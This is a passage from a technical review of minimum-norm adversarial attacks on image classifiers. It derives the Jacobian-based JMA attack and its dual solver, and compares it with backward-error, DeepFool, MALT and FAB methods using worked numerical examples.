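Singular vectors are also useful for comparing networks. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, studied image networks with an added linear layer that predicts how small volumes of the human visual cortex respond to a picture. For 50 such volumes at a time, they computed the Jacobian of the predictions with respect to the pixels. Its right singular vectors, the vᵢ above, are the image changes to which the predictions are most sensitive. Standard networks predicted the brain responses about equally well, but the most sensitive directions of different networks were almost perpendicular. Networks trained with adversarial examples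 added to their training data, a method called adversarial training, had more directions in common.

This suggests that effort depends on the network, and that a change that easily moves one network's code may have little effect on another's. The evidence on universal perturbations suggests otherwise, since Khrulkov and Oseledets found that their patterns often fooled networks other than the one they came from. Differences in method may explain the conflicting results. The universal patterns came from many images at once and had a Euclidean length of about 15 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, whereas McNeal and Ratan Murty used perturbations of length 5 made for single images.

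McNeal and Ratan Murty also work out how much less a single output moves when an attacker follows the long axis, v₁, instead of the best direction for that output, which is its gradient. A perturbation of the same length along v₁ moves the output only |cos φ| times as much, where φ is the angle between v₁ and the gradient. If the two are perpendicular, the output does not move at all, however far the code as a whole moves.

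When the code feeds a decoder, there are no labels to change, and a large movement of the code may be all the attacker needs. In *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, Khan and Storkey (2022) attacked variational autoencoders, which rebuild an image from a random code with a certain mean and spread. They added the matrices JᵀJ for the mean and the spread, then moved the image along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction the combined matrix stretches most. On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, the altered images looked the same as the originals, but their reconstructions were very different.

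### Measuring movement by the change in probabilities

Attacks based on Fisher information measure the change in the output probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. This avoids wasting effort on shifts that raise or lower all the logits by the same amount, which leave the probabilities unchanged. For a small perturbation δ, the divergence is approximately ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix of the output with respect to the image.

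In *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) write the Fisher information matrix F as JᵀGJ, where G converts a movement of the output into a divergence. Geometers call such a matrix a pullback metric, because it measures a movement of the input by the distance it produces in the output space. Replacing G with the identity matrix gives JᵀJ, which measures the Euclidean movement of the code.

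*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) shows that for a softmax classifier, F is the variance of the logits' gradients, with each gradient weighted by its class's probability. Taking the variance subtracts the average gradient, which removes anything the logits have in common. In the network where p raises both logits, the gradients are (10, 1) and (10, −1). If the classes are equally likely, the average is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The most sensitive direction is now q, the pixel value that changes the gap between the logits.

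Zhao and colleagues' one-step spectral attack moves the image along the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue, choosing the sign that raises the loss. They compared it with a single step along the loss gradient, searching in each case for the shortest step that changed the label. The spectral attack modestly reduced the average length, from 2.11 to 1.80 on MNIST, from 1.11 to 1.06 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.48 to 0.47 on ImageNet. With only two classes, there would be no gain, because the eigenvector and the loss gradient would lie along the same line. They can differ only when several rival classes have a noticeable probability.

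Tron and colleagues split the same attack into two steps and recomputed the direction after the first. The two-step attack fooled an MNIST classifier more often for the same total length. They note that this kind of attack works within a fixed budget and doesn't guarantee that the label will change.

Wei and colleagues use the eigenvector to make training examples. F has a row and a column for every input value, so they find its leading eigenvector from a much smaller matrix with one row and column per class. The same shortcut works for the effort formula, since JJᵀ is 10 by 10 for a classifier whose JᵀJ is 3,072 by 3,072. Wei and colleagues then replace each entry of the eigenvector with its sign, so the final perturbation is generally no longer the most disruptive one for its Euclidean length.

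They also describe δᵀFδ in terms of a Mahalanobis distance, but theirs is a distance between images, measured by the change in the output. The distance in JMA is between codes and measures the change required in the image.

### Predicting the perturbation from one number

Computing the largest singular value is easier than running an attack, so it would be convenient if that number alone showed how vulnerable an image was. Numerical analysts have a standard quantity of this kind, the condition number, which gives the worst-case relative change in the output per relative change in the input. Beerens and Higham define it for a classifier as

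μ = σ₁‖x‖ / ‖z‖,

where x is the image and z its logits. They computed μ for 1,000 correctly classified MNIST images, using a small network with one hidden layer, and compared it with the relative size of the best perturbation that an iterative version of the backward-error attack found. The correlation was −0.52. Images with higher condition numbers did tend to need smaller perturbations, but a straight-line relationship with a correlation of that size accounts for only about 27 per cent of the variation.

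For the attacks that change pixels in proportion to their values, a matching condition number did worse, with correlations of −0.33 and −0.34. Beerens and Higham suggest that these attacks need larger perturbations, for which the linear approximation is less accurate.

Even in a linear network, the condition number could not determine the smallest perturbation, because it depends on the length of the ellipse's long axis but not on where the target region lies. Two images can have identical Jacobians and logits of the same overall size, yet one may be close to a decision boundary and the other far away. The nearest boundary may also lie in a direction that requires a larger input change, where σ₁ is irrelevant.

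Zhao and colleagues found a clearer pattern with the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix. In a plot of 800 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the size of the smallest perturbation that changed the label fell roughly linearly as the logarithm of the eigenvalue rose. They give no correlation coefficient to compare directly with −0.52.

The two-class case suggests why the Fisher eigenvalue might do better. In that case, the eigenvalue equals p(1 − p) times the squared length of the gradient of the logit gap, where p is the probability of the predicted class. For a confident network, the logarithm of p(1 − p) is approximately minus the gap. The eigenvalue therefore reflects both how sensitive the logits are and how far they have to move, whereas the condition number does not include the gap.

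## Finding the cheapest point in the target region

The effort formula puts a cost on every displacement, and the classifier's decision rule supplies the inequalities that a displacement must satisfy. The attacker wants the cheapest displacement that satisfies them all:

minimise ½dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d subject to Ad ≤ b.

Each row of A and b holds one inequality. For one-hot and code-word classifiers, the row of A for rival class i is cᵢ − cₜ, and the matching entry of b is gₜᵢ, the target's current lead over that rival. For multi-label classifiers, each row holds the sign condition for one label. The factor of ½ simplifies the derivatives and does not change the solution.

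The effort is a bowl-shaped function of d and the target region is convex, so exactly one point in the region requires the least effort when J has full rank. General-purpose software can find this point directly. Tondi and colleagues first convert the problem into an equivalent one, its dual, which has simpler constraints and no matrix inverse.

### Deriving the dual

Give each inequality k a weight λₖ that is zero or positive, and add the weighted violations to the cost:

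L(d, λ) = ½dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d + λᵀ(Ad − b).

If d satisfies every inequality, Ad − b has no positive entries, so the added term is zero or negative. The minimum of L over all displacements therefore cannot exceed the lowest objective value among the permitted ones, so any choice of weights gives a lower bound on that value. The dual problem is to find the weights that give the highest bound.

For fixed weights, L is lowest where its derivative with respect to d is zero:

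(JJᵀ)⁻¹d + Aᵀλ = 0, so d = −JJᵀAᵀλ.

With this d, the first term of L becomes ½λᵀA(JJᵀ)Aᵀλ and the second becomes −λᵀA(JJᵀ)Aᵀλ − bᵀλ. They add up to −½λᵀA(JJᵀ)Aᵀλ − bᵀλ. Making this as large as possible is the same as making its negative as small as possible, so the dual is

minimise ½λᵀA(JJᵀ)Aᵀλ + bᵀλ over λ ≥ 0.

For a convex quadratic cost with linear inequalities, the highest lower bound equals the true minimum, so nothing is lost in the conversion. To recover the perturbation, the attacker puts d into the earlier formula δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d, where the inverse cancels:

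δ = −JᵀAᵀλ.

Each row of −AJ is a gradient, the direction in pixel space that improves one condition fastest. The smallest perturbation that meets all the conditions is a weighted sum of these gradients. For a one-hot classifier, it is the sum over rival classes of λᵢ times the gradient of the target's lead over rival i. Only conditions that this perturbation just meets can have positive weight, because relaxing any other condition would not allow a smaller perturbation.

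### A two-label example

In the two-input network from the discussion of effort, J has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose the network's two code entries are the logits for "car" and "person", currently −2 and −1, and the attacker wants to switch both labels on. The "car" logit must rise by at least 2 and the "person" logit by at least 1.

The nearest point in the target region is the displacement (2, 1), which brings both logits to zero and requires an effort of 2.24, as found earlier.

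Written as Ad ≤ b, the conditions are −d₁ ≤ −2 and −d₂ ≤ −1, so A is minus the identity matrix and b is (−2, −1). The two minus signs in A(JJᵀ)Aᵀ cancel, leaving JJᵀ, whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, 2). The dual is therefore to minimise

½λ₁² + λ₁λ₂ + λ₂² − 2λ₁ − λ₂

over weights that are not negative. Without that restriction, the minimum would be at λ = (3, −1), which gives the perturbation (2, −1). This is the perturbation that lands exactly on the nearest point. The negative weight corresponds to lowering q by 1 to keep the "person" logit from rising past its threshold, an effort that does nothing for the attacker.

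With the restriction in place, the minimum is at λ = (2, 0), and the perturbation is

δ = 2 × (1, 0) + 0 × (1, 1) = (2, 0).

Raising p by 2 raises both logits by 2, so "car" ends at 0 and "person" at 1. The shortest attack overshoots the "person" threshold by 1, and its length is 2 instead of 2.24.

The weights also show which requirements would take more effort to tighten. λ₁ = 2 is the rate at which half the squared effort grows as the required rise in "car" increases. λ₂ = 0 means that a slightly stricter requirement on "person" would take no extra effort. The perturbation would be the same if the attacker required that logit to rise by any amount up to 2.

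### Solving the dual one weight at a time

Tondi and colleagues solve the dual with the sequential coordinate-wise algorithm, which adjusts one weight at a time. A condition's margin is how much room it has to spare under the current weights, and a negative margin means the linearised network still violates the condition. The list of margins is b − Ad, which equals A(JJᵀ)Aᵀλ + b.

1. Set every weight to zero, so that the margins equal b.
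2. Choose a condition and change its weight by minus its margin, divided by the squared length of its gradient. This brings the margin exactly to zero. If the new weight would be negative, set it to zero instead.
3. Update the other margins, because a pixel change that helps one condition usually affects the rest.
4. Move on to the next condition, and keep going through the list until the weights settle.

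Each step finds the best value of one weight with the others held fixed, so the quantity that the dual minimises never rises.

In the example, the margins start at −2 for "car" and −1 for "person". Raising the weight of "car" to 2 changes them to 0 and 1. "Person" now has a positive margin, so its weight stays at zero and the solver is finished.

Starting with "person" takes longer but shows why the solver needs to revisit weights it has already set. It first gives "person" a weight of ½, for a perturbation of (½, ½), and then "car" a weight of 1½, for a perturbation of (2, ½). Both conditions now hold, so a greedy method that dealt with each label once would stop here, with a perturbation of length 2.06. The solver returns to "person", finds a margin of 1½, and cuts its weight to zero. This leaves the condition for "car" short by ½, and raising the weight of "car" to 2 gives the shortest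 perturbation that meets both conditions, (2, 0).

Changing one weight means updating every margin, so the work per update is proportional to the number of inequalities, and the work for a full round over all the weights is proportional to the square of that number. This is manageable even for a large one-hot classifier such as Tondi and colleagues' largest, which has 2,000 classes and therefore 1,999 weights.

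If there are more inequalities than code entries, several sets of weights may be equally good. They all give the same perturbation.

### The same answer as a projection

The attacker can reach this result without ever defining effort. Replacing d with Jδ turns the original problem into one about pixels:

minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to AJδ ≤ b.

Each inequality now confines the image to one side of a decision boundary of the linearised network, which is a flat surface in the space of images. Together, the inequalities define the set of images that the linearised network would assign to the target. The attacker wants the image in this set that is closest to the original. This is the projection of the original image onto the set.

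To find the dual, we add the weighted violations as before, which gives ½‖δ‖² + λᵀ(AJδ − b). Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives δ = −JᵀAᵀλ, and substituting this back gives the same dual. The calculation does not need the Mahalanobis distance, though that distance helps us understand what the attack does in the space of codes.

In the two-label example, the change in pixel p must be at least 2, and the changes in pixels p and q must add up to at least 1. The smallest change that satisfies both conditions is (2, 0).

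The full-rank requirement comes from the effort formula, and the attack can work without it. For example, J never has full rank when the code is the softmax probabilities, but the projection usually still exists because the inequalities involve only differences between J's rows.

The solver fails to converge when no perturbation satisfies all the inequalities at once. Suppose two labels have identical gradients, one is on and the other off, and the attacker wants to swap them. Any small change moves both logits by the same amount in the same direction, so the linearised task is impossible and the solver's weights grow without limit. This may be why JMA failed in the cases where Tondi and colleagues found a Jacobian without full rank.

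The dual is a much smaller problem than the projection. The projection has one unknown per pixel value, or 150,528 for a 224 by 224 colour image, while the dual has one per inequality, or 20 for a classifier with 20 labels. The image size matters only for computing J and JJᵀ and for building the final perturbation.

Neither form keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. Tondi and colleagues leave this constraint out of the derivation, reasoning that a small perturbation will rarely violate it, and clip the image afterwards. Clipping can spoil the result, because many pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are already at zero and any decrease to them is lost. Including the limits would add two inequalities per pixel value, and the dual would no longer be small.

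### Why the attack needs every inequality

A simpler targeted attack would use only one inequality, requiring the target to overtake the class that is currently winning. The dual then has a single weight, and the solution is a short formula:

δ = (zᵢ − zₜ)(∇zₜ − ∇zᵢ) / ‖∇zₜ − ∇zᵢ‖²,

where i is the current class and ∇zᵢ is the gradient of its logit. This perturbation is as short or shorter than the one that uses every inequality, but another class may win.

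Suppose a classifier has logits of 1 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and 0 for "fox", and the attacker wants "dog". The classifier has two inputs, p and q, and the gradients of the logits with respect to (p, q) are (−1, 0) for "cat", (0, 0) for "dog" and (1, −1) for "fox". Raising p lowers "cat" and raises "fox", while raising q lowers "fox", and neither input affects "dog".

The attacker only needs to raise p by 1 for "dog" to draw level with "cat", so the short formula gives δ = (1, 0). The predicted logits are then 0 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and 1 for "fox", which makes "fox" the top class instead of the target, "dog".

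Using both inequalities adds the condition that the logit for "dog" must not fall below the logit for "fox", so q must rise at least as much as p. The smallest perturbation that satisfies both is δ = (1, 1), with weights of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "fox". All three predicted logits are then 0, so a small further push is needed to break the tie. The perturbation's length is 1.41 instead of 1 because of the added "fox" condition.

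The coordinate-wise solver produces the faulty answer before converging to this one. Its first update gives "cat" a weight of 1, for a perturbation of (1, 0). It then gives "fox" a weight of ½, which changes the perturbation to (½, ½), so "cat" scores above the target again. The perturbation is (¾, ¾) after the second round and (⅞, ⅞) after the third. The error halves each round, so after ten rounds the perturbation is within a tenth of a per cent of (1, 1).

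With three logits and two inputs, J cannot have full row rank here, so JJᵀ has no inverse. The effort formula therefore does not apply, but the dual still works.

### How the formulation developed

Most of these ideas appeared well before JMA. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) linearised a network's softmax outputs and asked what perturbation would make a given class overtake the current one. Their formula has the same form as the short one above, with probabilities in place of logits. They noted that the condition is "necessary but not sufficient" for the chosen class to win, which is the difficulty with "fox".

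This didn't matter because they wanted an untargeted attack. They computed the perturbation for each rival and kept the shortest. Every other rival needs a perturbation at least that long to draw level with the current class, so no shorter perturbation can change the label, and no other rival can already be ahead when the chosen one draws level. In the example, "fox" can draw level with "cat" at a length of 0.45, so the untargeted attack would choose it. DeepFool, from the same year, uses the same calculation.

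On an MNIST network, Huang and colleagues found that these perturbations consistently reduced accuracy more than perturbations of the same length along the loss gradient, but only slightly. Computing these perturbations requires a gradient for every class, whereas the loss requires only one, so they used the loss gradient when they trained networks on adversarial examples.

Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, put several attacks into one framework. They linearised the gap between the current class and its strongest rival, then found either the smallest perturbation that closes the gap or the perturbation of a fixed size that reduces it most. Minimising the size gives the same kind of step as DeepFool, although the strongest rival at the start is not always the easiest class to reach. For a targeted attack, they suggested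 replacing the strongest rival with the target class. The attack still compares only two classes, so it would choose (1, 0) in the example.

*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018), a longer paper by the same researchers, does use the whole Jacobian, but for networks that output quantities, such as the colours of a picture, instead of classes. The aim there is to move the output as far as possible with a perturbation of limited size, and there is no target region. The paper also contains a minimum-norm problem with a linear inequality, but it does not combine this with the full-Jacobian attack into a targeted attack on a classifier.

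(The closed form that Balda and colleagues print for the smallest perturbation has a slip in an exponent. For Euclidean length, it divides by the length of the gradient where it should divide by the square. Their lower bound on the length of the perturbation is correct.)

The combination came from numerical analysis. Computers round numbers, so a program usually returns a slightly wrong answer. In the 1950s and 1960s, James Wilkinson developed and popularised a way of judging such an answer by the smallest change to the input that would make it exactly right. The size of that change is the backward error. If it is no larger than the uncertainty already in the data, the answer is as good as anyone could expect.

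Beuzeville, Boudier and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to neural networks in *Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis*. The attacker seeks a wrong answer, and the backward error is the size of the smallest perturbation that produces it. They derived closed formulas and an algorithm, and described the resulting attacks as optimal by construction and therefore smaller than those of existing gradient-based methods. The one-step attack is guaranteed to be optimal only for the linearised network.

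Beerens and Higham set out the one-step version in full. In the linearised network, the smallest perturbation that produces a particular output ŷ is J⁺(ŷ − z), where J⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of J and z is the current output. The attacker then chooses the ŷ that makes this perturbation smallest, among all outputs whose largest entry belongs to the target class. That condition imposes an inequality for every rival class, and the earlier targeted formulas lacked these inequalities.

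*Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2022) used the projection form a year later. It minimises half the squared length of the perturbation, subject to the target's score being at least as large as every other score. Its first-order subproblem linearises the scores and keeps the same objective. For a first step from the original image, this is exactly the projection described above, again with no inverse. The full method repeats the calculation and adds second derivatives.

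### The backward-error attack and JMA side by side

JMA appeared as a preprint in January 2024. For one-hot targets, its optimisation problem is the same as the backward-error problem in different notation. Write the new output as ŷ = z + d. When J has full rank, J⁺ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹, so

‖J⁺(ŷ − z)‖² = dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d.

The conditions match too, since ŷᵢ ≤ ŷₜ is the one-hot inequality written for the new output. The two attacks therefore have the same target point and compute the same perturbation.

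| | Backward-error attack | JMA |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | New output ŷ | Displacement d, then weights λ |
| Quantity minimised | ‖J⁺(ŷ − z)‖ | ½dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d |
| Conditions for a one-hot target | ŷᵢ ≤ ŷₜ | dᵢ − dₜ ≤ zₜ − zᵢ |
| Perturbation | J⁺(ŷ − z) | −JᵀAᵀλ |
| Solver | General-purpose convex solver | Coordinate-wise solver for the dual |
| Outputs covered | One-hot | One-hot, code-word and multi-label |

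Tondi and colleagues don't mention the backward-error work in their survey of related attacks or in their comparison of JMA with earlier attacks. They present JMA as solving the original problem of Szegedy and colleagues under a first-order approximation, unlike earlier methods, which they describe as greedy or as solving a different problem. The backward-error attack had already solved the original problem under a first-order approximation for one-hot classifiers.

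The two formulations differ when J lacks full rank. The pseudo-inverse ignores any part of a displacement that no perturbation can produce, so an impossible displacement can appear to require no effort. In the "cat", "dog" and "fox" example, no pixel affects the "dog" logit. Yet raising "dog" by 1 and leaving the other logits alone satisfies every inequality, and J⁺ maps this displacement to a zero perturbation. The one-step backward-error attack would therefore select this displacement as the best solution and leave the image unchanged. JMA's dual gives (1, 1), even though the derivation in terms of effort no longer holds. The case is contrived, because image classifiers normally have far more inputs than logits, but it is a good reason to prefer the dual or the projection. The iterative backward-error attack avoids the problem by explicitly requiring Jδ = ŷ − z.

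The attacks also differ in how they use the perturbation. Because the real network is nonlinear, the perturbed image may land short of the boundary or well past it. Beerens and Higham therefore treat the perturbation as a direction. They try a fine grid of multiples of it, clipping the pixel values each time, and take the smallest multiple that gives the target class. If none works by the time the perturbation is as long as the image vector, they count the attack as a failure.

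JMA adds the perturbation at its full length, clips the image and checks the class. If the attack succeeds, JMA runs a binary search between the original image and the new one to look for a shorter perturbation that still works. If the attack fails, JMA moves on to the iterative procedure instead of trying a longer step in the same direction. Binary search needs fewer evaluations of the network than testing a fine grid of points along the path, but it may miss the earliest crossing when the path crosses the boundary several times.

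### What JMA adds

JMA's main contribution to the formulation is to extend it to more types of output. It writes the conditions in terms of class strings, so the same dual also handles code-word classifiers, which the backward-error papers don't cover. The mathematical step is small, since it replaces one matrix of constraints with another. Its practical value is greater, because attacks designed for one-hot classifiers are poorly suited to code words. JMA has less to gain on one-hot classifiers, where Tondi and colleagues say that changing one or two logits at a time is already close to optimal.

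For multi-label classifiers, the sign conditions keep the dual small, with one weight per label. Earlier attacks on these classifiers also used Jacobians. Tondi and colleagues describe an extension of DeepFool that linearises the network and computes a perturbation from the distance between each label's score and its threshold. They call it greedy and say that it often produces very large distortions. In the "car" and "person" example, any method that tried to bring both logits exactly to their thresholds would choose (2, −1), adding distortion to hold "person" back. Another attack, MLA-LP, minimises the largest change to any pixel value while requiring a linearised loss to fall below a limit. This is a linear programme, so it is easy to solve, but it measures the perturbation's size differently and replaces the separate label conditions with one on the loss.

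The dual solver is JMA's other addition. Beerens and Higham pass their problem to a general-purpose solver, with a matrix that has a row for every pixel value. Beuzeville and colleagues do the same in their 2022 paper, where the perturbation is the unknown. JMA needs only the small matrix A(JJᵀ)Aᵀ and a simple rule for updating one weight at a time. This reduces the computation for large images but does not make the perturbation any smaller. On a one-hot classifier with a full-rank Jacobian, all three methods would take the same first step from the original image if their solvers ran to convergence.

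## When one step is not enough

The smallest perturbation for the linearised network may fail on the real one, because the Jacobian changes as the image changes. Suppose that the attacker moves the image a distance s in a fixed direction, and that the target's lead over its only rival is

−1 + s − 0.1s².

At the original image the lead grows at a rate of 1, so the linear prediction is a tie at s = 1. But by then the rate has dropped to 0.8 and the lead is still −0.1. The lead actually reaches zero at about s = 1.127. If the rate rose instead, the full step would go past the boundary and distort the image more than necessary.

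Clipping causes a separate error. Suppose that lowering pixel p and raising pixel q each increase the target's lead by 1 per unit, and that the lead must rise by 0.6. The smallest perturbation lowers p by 0.3 and raises q by 0.3. If p is already at zero, clipping undoes the change to p and the lead rises by only 0.3, even in a linear network. An attacker who took the limit into account would leave p unchanged and raise q by 0.6.

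### How far the linear prediction holds

Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured the first kind of error in seven image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a code for other software to use. They compared the code's actual movement with the movement the Jacobian predicts. For each image, they recorded the perturbation size at which the squared lengths of the two movements first differed by more than about 10 per cent, or the cosine of the angle between them fell below 0.9.

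Sizes here are in grey levels. One grey level is a typical change of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, which for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a Euclidean length of 1.52. In random directions, the median limit ranged from 0.05 grey levels for one encoder to 0.31 for another. Rounding an image to whole pixel values introduces an error of about 0.29 grey levels.

The limit was much shorter along the Jacobian's leading singular direction, where a given perturbation moves the code farthest. In four of the seven encoders, the median limit was at or below the smallest size tested, 0.0066 grey levels. From the start, the code also moved less than predicted, as in the curve above. An attack that looks for small perturbations tends to favour sensitive directions, so its full step may often fall short. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that DeepFool tended to need more iterations on images where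 the linear prediction failed sooner.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) describes a similar pattern in small networks trained on MNIST. The linear prediction's cosine stayed above 0.95 up to a distance of about 0.4 in the most sensitive directions and about 1.2 in the least sensitive. Before training, this distance was 0.2 to 0.4 in every direction.

A prediction that is off by more than 10 per cent can still give the attacker the right direction. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) distinguish three scales. Very close to an image, a network built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged) is exactly linear. Far away, it is highly non-linear. The "mesoscopic" scale lies in between, at the typical distance to the nearest adversarial example. They argue that networks are almost linear at this scale, meaning that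 the change in the gradient becomes negligible relative to the gradient's length as the number of inputs grows.

They prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, when the training images lie in a flat ℓ-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space and training changes only the first layer. For perturbations of length R perpendicular to that subspace, the gradient's perpendicular part changes by at most roughly R/√(d − ℓ), ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that shrinks as the hidden layer widens. The length of the perpendicular part stays above a constant, so its relative change is small when d − ℓ is large.

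Melamed and colleagues' measurements on real networks are less conclusive. They moved images from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet to the edge of a fixed budget in 100 small steps and tracked the gradient. It barely changed in random directions but changed more in adversarial ones. The relative change in adversarial directions was nearly the same on both datasets, although the ImageNet images had almost 50 times as many input values. They take this as support, but their definition requires the change to shrink towards zero as inputs are added. They also used different networks and budgets for the two datasets. All the networks were built to resist attack, so the results may not apply to ordinary ones.

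There is better evidence that the Jacobian at the original image is accurate enough for choosing a target class. MALT ranks the 100 highest-scoring classes by score gap divided by the length of the gradient difference, then runs an iterative attack toward each of the top nine. It succeeded on every image where AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, succeeded, and on a few more. On ImageNet it was about five times faster. But ranking classes requires less accuracy than locating a boundary, which MALT leaves to the iterative attack.

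In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study convolutional networks (the kind most often used on images) that have random weights and a yes-or-no output. They prove that one gradient step, with a length that does not grow with the size of the image, flips the output with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, this length is within a constant factor of the smallest that could flip the output.

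The core of the proof is a bound on how much the gradient changes. With high probability, the output at the original image has absolute value at most a, and the gradient there has length at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most C/3, so its length remains at least 2C/3. Following it for a distance of 2a/C therefore changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to flip the sign.

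The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, widths that do not increase too much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU. It does not cover trained networks, where linearity can behave differently. In Szymkowiak and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the range of the linear prediction in untrained networks was inversely proportional to depth. After training, it was nearly the same at every depth.

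In a ReLU network, each pattern of active and inactive units defines a flat-sided region of image space where the network is exactly linear. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, state the targeted problem for one such region. It has the same objective and class inequalities as the projection described earlier, plus the pixel limits and the inequalities that keep the image inside the region. Its exact solution is the smallest successful perturbation in that region.

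Solving this problem for every region would give the true minimum, but there are far too many. Croce and colleagues therefore sample points near the best adversarial image so far and solve an untargeted version of the problem in 400 or 500 regions. Their solver needs only products of the constraint matrix with vectors, so it never stores the matrix, and it handled networks with more than 2.5 million units.

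In a ReLU network, JMA ignores the inequalities that bound the current linear region, so it assumes that the region continues indefinitely. An attacker can check this assumption by comparing the active units before and after the full step. If the same units are active, the linear prediction was exact, although a shorter perturbation may still exist in another region.

### JMA's loop

JMA deals with these errors by repeating the calculation:

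1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image, solve the dual, add the full perturbation δ*, clip the image and check its class.
2. If the attack fails, go back to the image before the full step, move a fixed distance ε in the direction of δ*, and return to step 1.
3. If the attack succeeds, use binary search to look for a smaller perturbation that still works.

Tondi and colleagues allow up to 200 iterations and six steps of binary search in their experiments. Going back after a full step fails keeps the image close to the point where the attacker measured the Jacobian. The failed step still supplies a direction, and on each iteration the attack can again succeed with a single full step.

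The paper describes the binary search inconsistently. In the text, the search runs between the successful image and the original, but in the pseudocode it runs back only to x − δ*, the image before the last full step. The two procedures are equivalent if the first full step succeeds, but they can give different results if it fails. The journal version contains the same inconsistency.

In the curved example, the linear prediction always overestimates the next gain, so every full step falls short. With ε = 0.1, the image is at s = 1.1 after 11 small steps, and the next full step reaches 1.1269, just before the boundary. The attack then returns to 1.1 and takes another small step to 1.2, which crosses the boundary. On the next pass all the conditions already hold, so δ* is zero and the attack counts as successful. Since x and x − δ* are then the same image, the pseudocode has nothing to search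 and leaves the distortion at 1.2. A search back to the original image would reduce the distortion to about 1.13. With ε = 0.5, the pseudocode would stop at 1.5.

Searching back toward the original input is therefore the better choice. It cannot make the result worse as long as the attack keeps the shortest successful perturbation it has found.

The pseudocode also may not restore the previous image after a failure, because it subtracts the full δ* from an image it has already clipped. In the clipping example, let p start at 0 and q at 0.2. The full step would take them to −0.3 and 0.5, and clipping changes the first value to 0. Subtracting δ* then gives 0.3 and 0.2, so p has risen by 0.3 and the target's lead has fallen by the same amount. Storing the image before each full step avoids this. The subtraction may be careless notation, but following it literally would add distortion with each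 failure.

### Keeping the total perturbation small

Each pass of JMA minimises the perturbation from the current image, not the total change from the original.

Suppose that earlier steps have already changed two pixel values by (0, 0.5), and that the current Jacobian requires one more unit along the first axis. The shortest next step is (1, 0), which makes the total change (1, 0.5), with a length of 1.12. The longer step (1, −0.5) also satisfies the condition and cancels the earlier sideways movement, so the total change is (1, 0), with a length of 1. Binary search would not remove the extra length from the first result, because (1, 0.5) is already on the boundary and moving back towards either the last image or the original leaves the target region.

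The iterative backward-error attack, as Beerens and Higham describe it, minimises the total. Let Δ be the perturbation so far, δ the next change, x the current image and z its output. Each pass solves

minimise ‖Δ + δ‖ subject to Jδ = ŷ − z, (I − G)ŷ ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

The second condition puts the predicted output ŷ in the target region, and the third keeps every pixel value in range. The attack then adds only a fraction α of δ and recomputes the Jacobian. Every image between x and x + δ is valid because both x and x + δ are, so the attack doesn't need to clip pixel values at this stage. After a set number of passes, the attack scales the total perturbation as the one-step version does.

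Unlike JMA's fixed distance ε, the fraction α gives steps that shrink as the image gets closer to the target. In a linear network with α = ½, the image would have covered half the distance after one pass, three-quarters after two and seven-eighths after three. The final scaling covers the rest.

Including the pixel limits means each pass requires more computation. For a 28 by 28 greyscale image and ten classes, the solver must find 784 pixel changes and ten outputs, while JMA's dual has nine weights.

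The correction for drift does not require the larger problem. Write the new total as u = Δ + δ. The linearised conditions AJδ ≤ b become

AJu ≤ b + AJΔ.

The attacker could therefore use JMA's solver to minimise the total perturbation by replacing b with b + AJΔ in the dual. The result, −JᵀAᵀλ, would be the new total perturbation instead of the next step. The attacker would still have to deal with pixel limits separately.

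Minimising the total relies more on the current linear approximation, since the step that cancels earlier drift can be longer. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) offers a compromise in an untargeted attack called FAB. FAB picks the nearest linearised boundary and finds two points on it, the one closest to the current image and the one closest to the original. The next image is a weighted average of the two. The original's point gets a small weight when the current image is near the boundary, because the approximation is most reliable there, and the weight never exceeds a set maximum.

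Whenever FAB finds an adversarial image, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there. In the drift example, with a maximum weight of 0.1 and no deliberate overshoot, the first pass gives a total of (1, 0.45). Each later pass reduces the sideways part by about 18 per cent, and after ten more passes it is down to 0.06. FAB finishes with a short search along the line to the original image.

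FAB also accounts for the pixel limits when it projects an image onto a boundary, whereas DeepFool projects first and clips afterwards. With a single boundary, FAB's projection takes little more work than sorting the pixel values. If no valid image lies on the linearised boundary, FAB moves to the valid image closest to it. A targeted attack must satisfy several inequalities at once, so it cannot use the single-boundary method directly.

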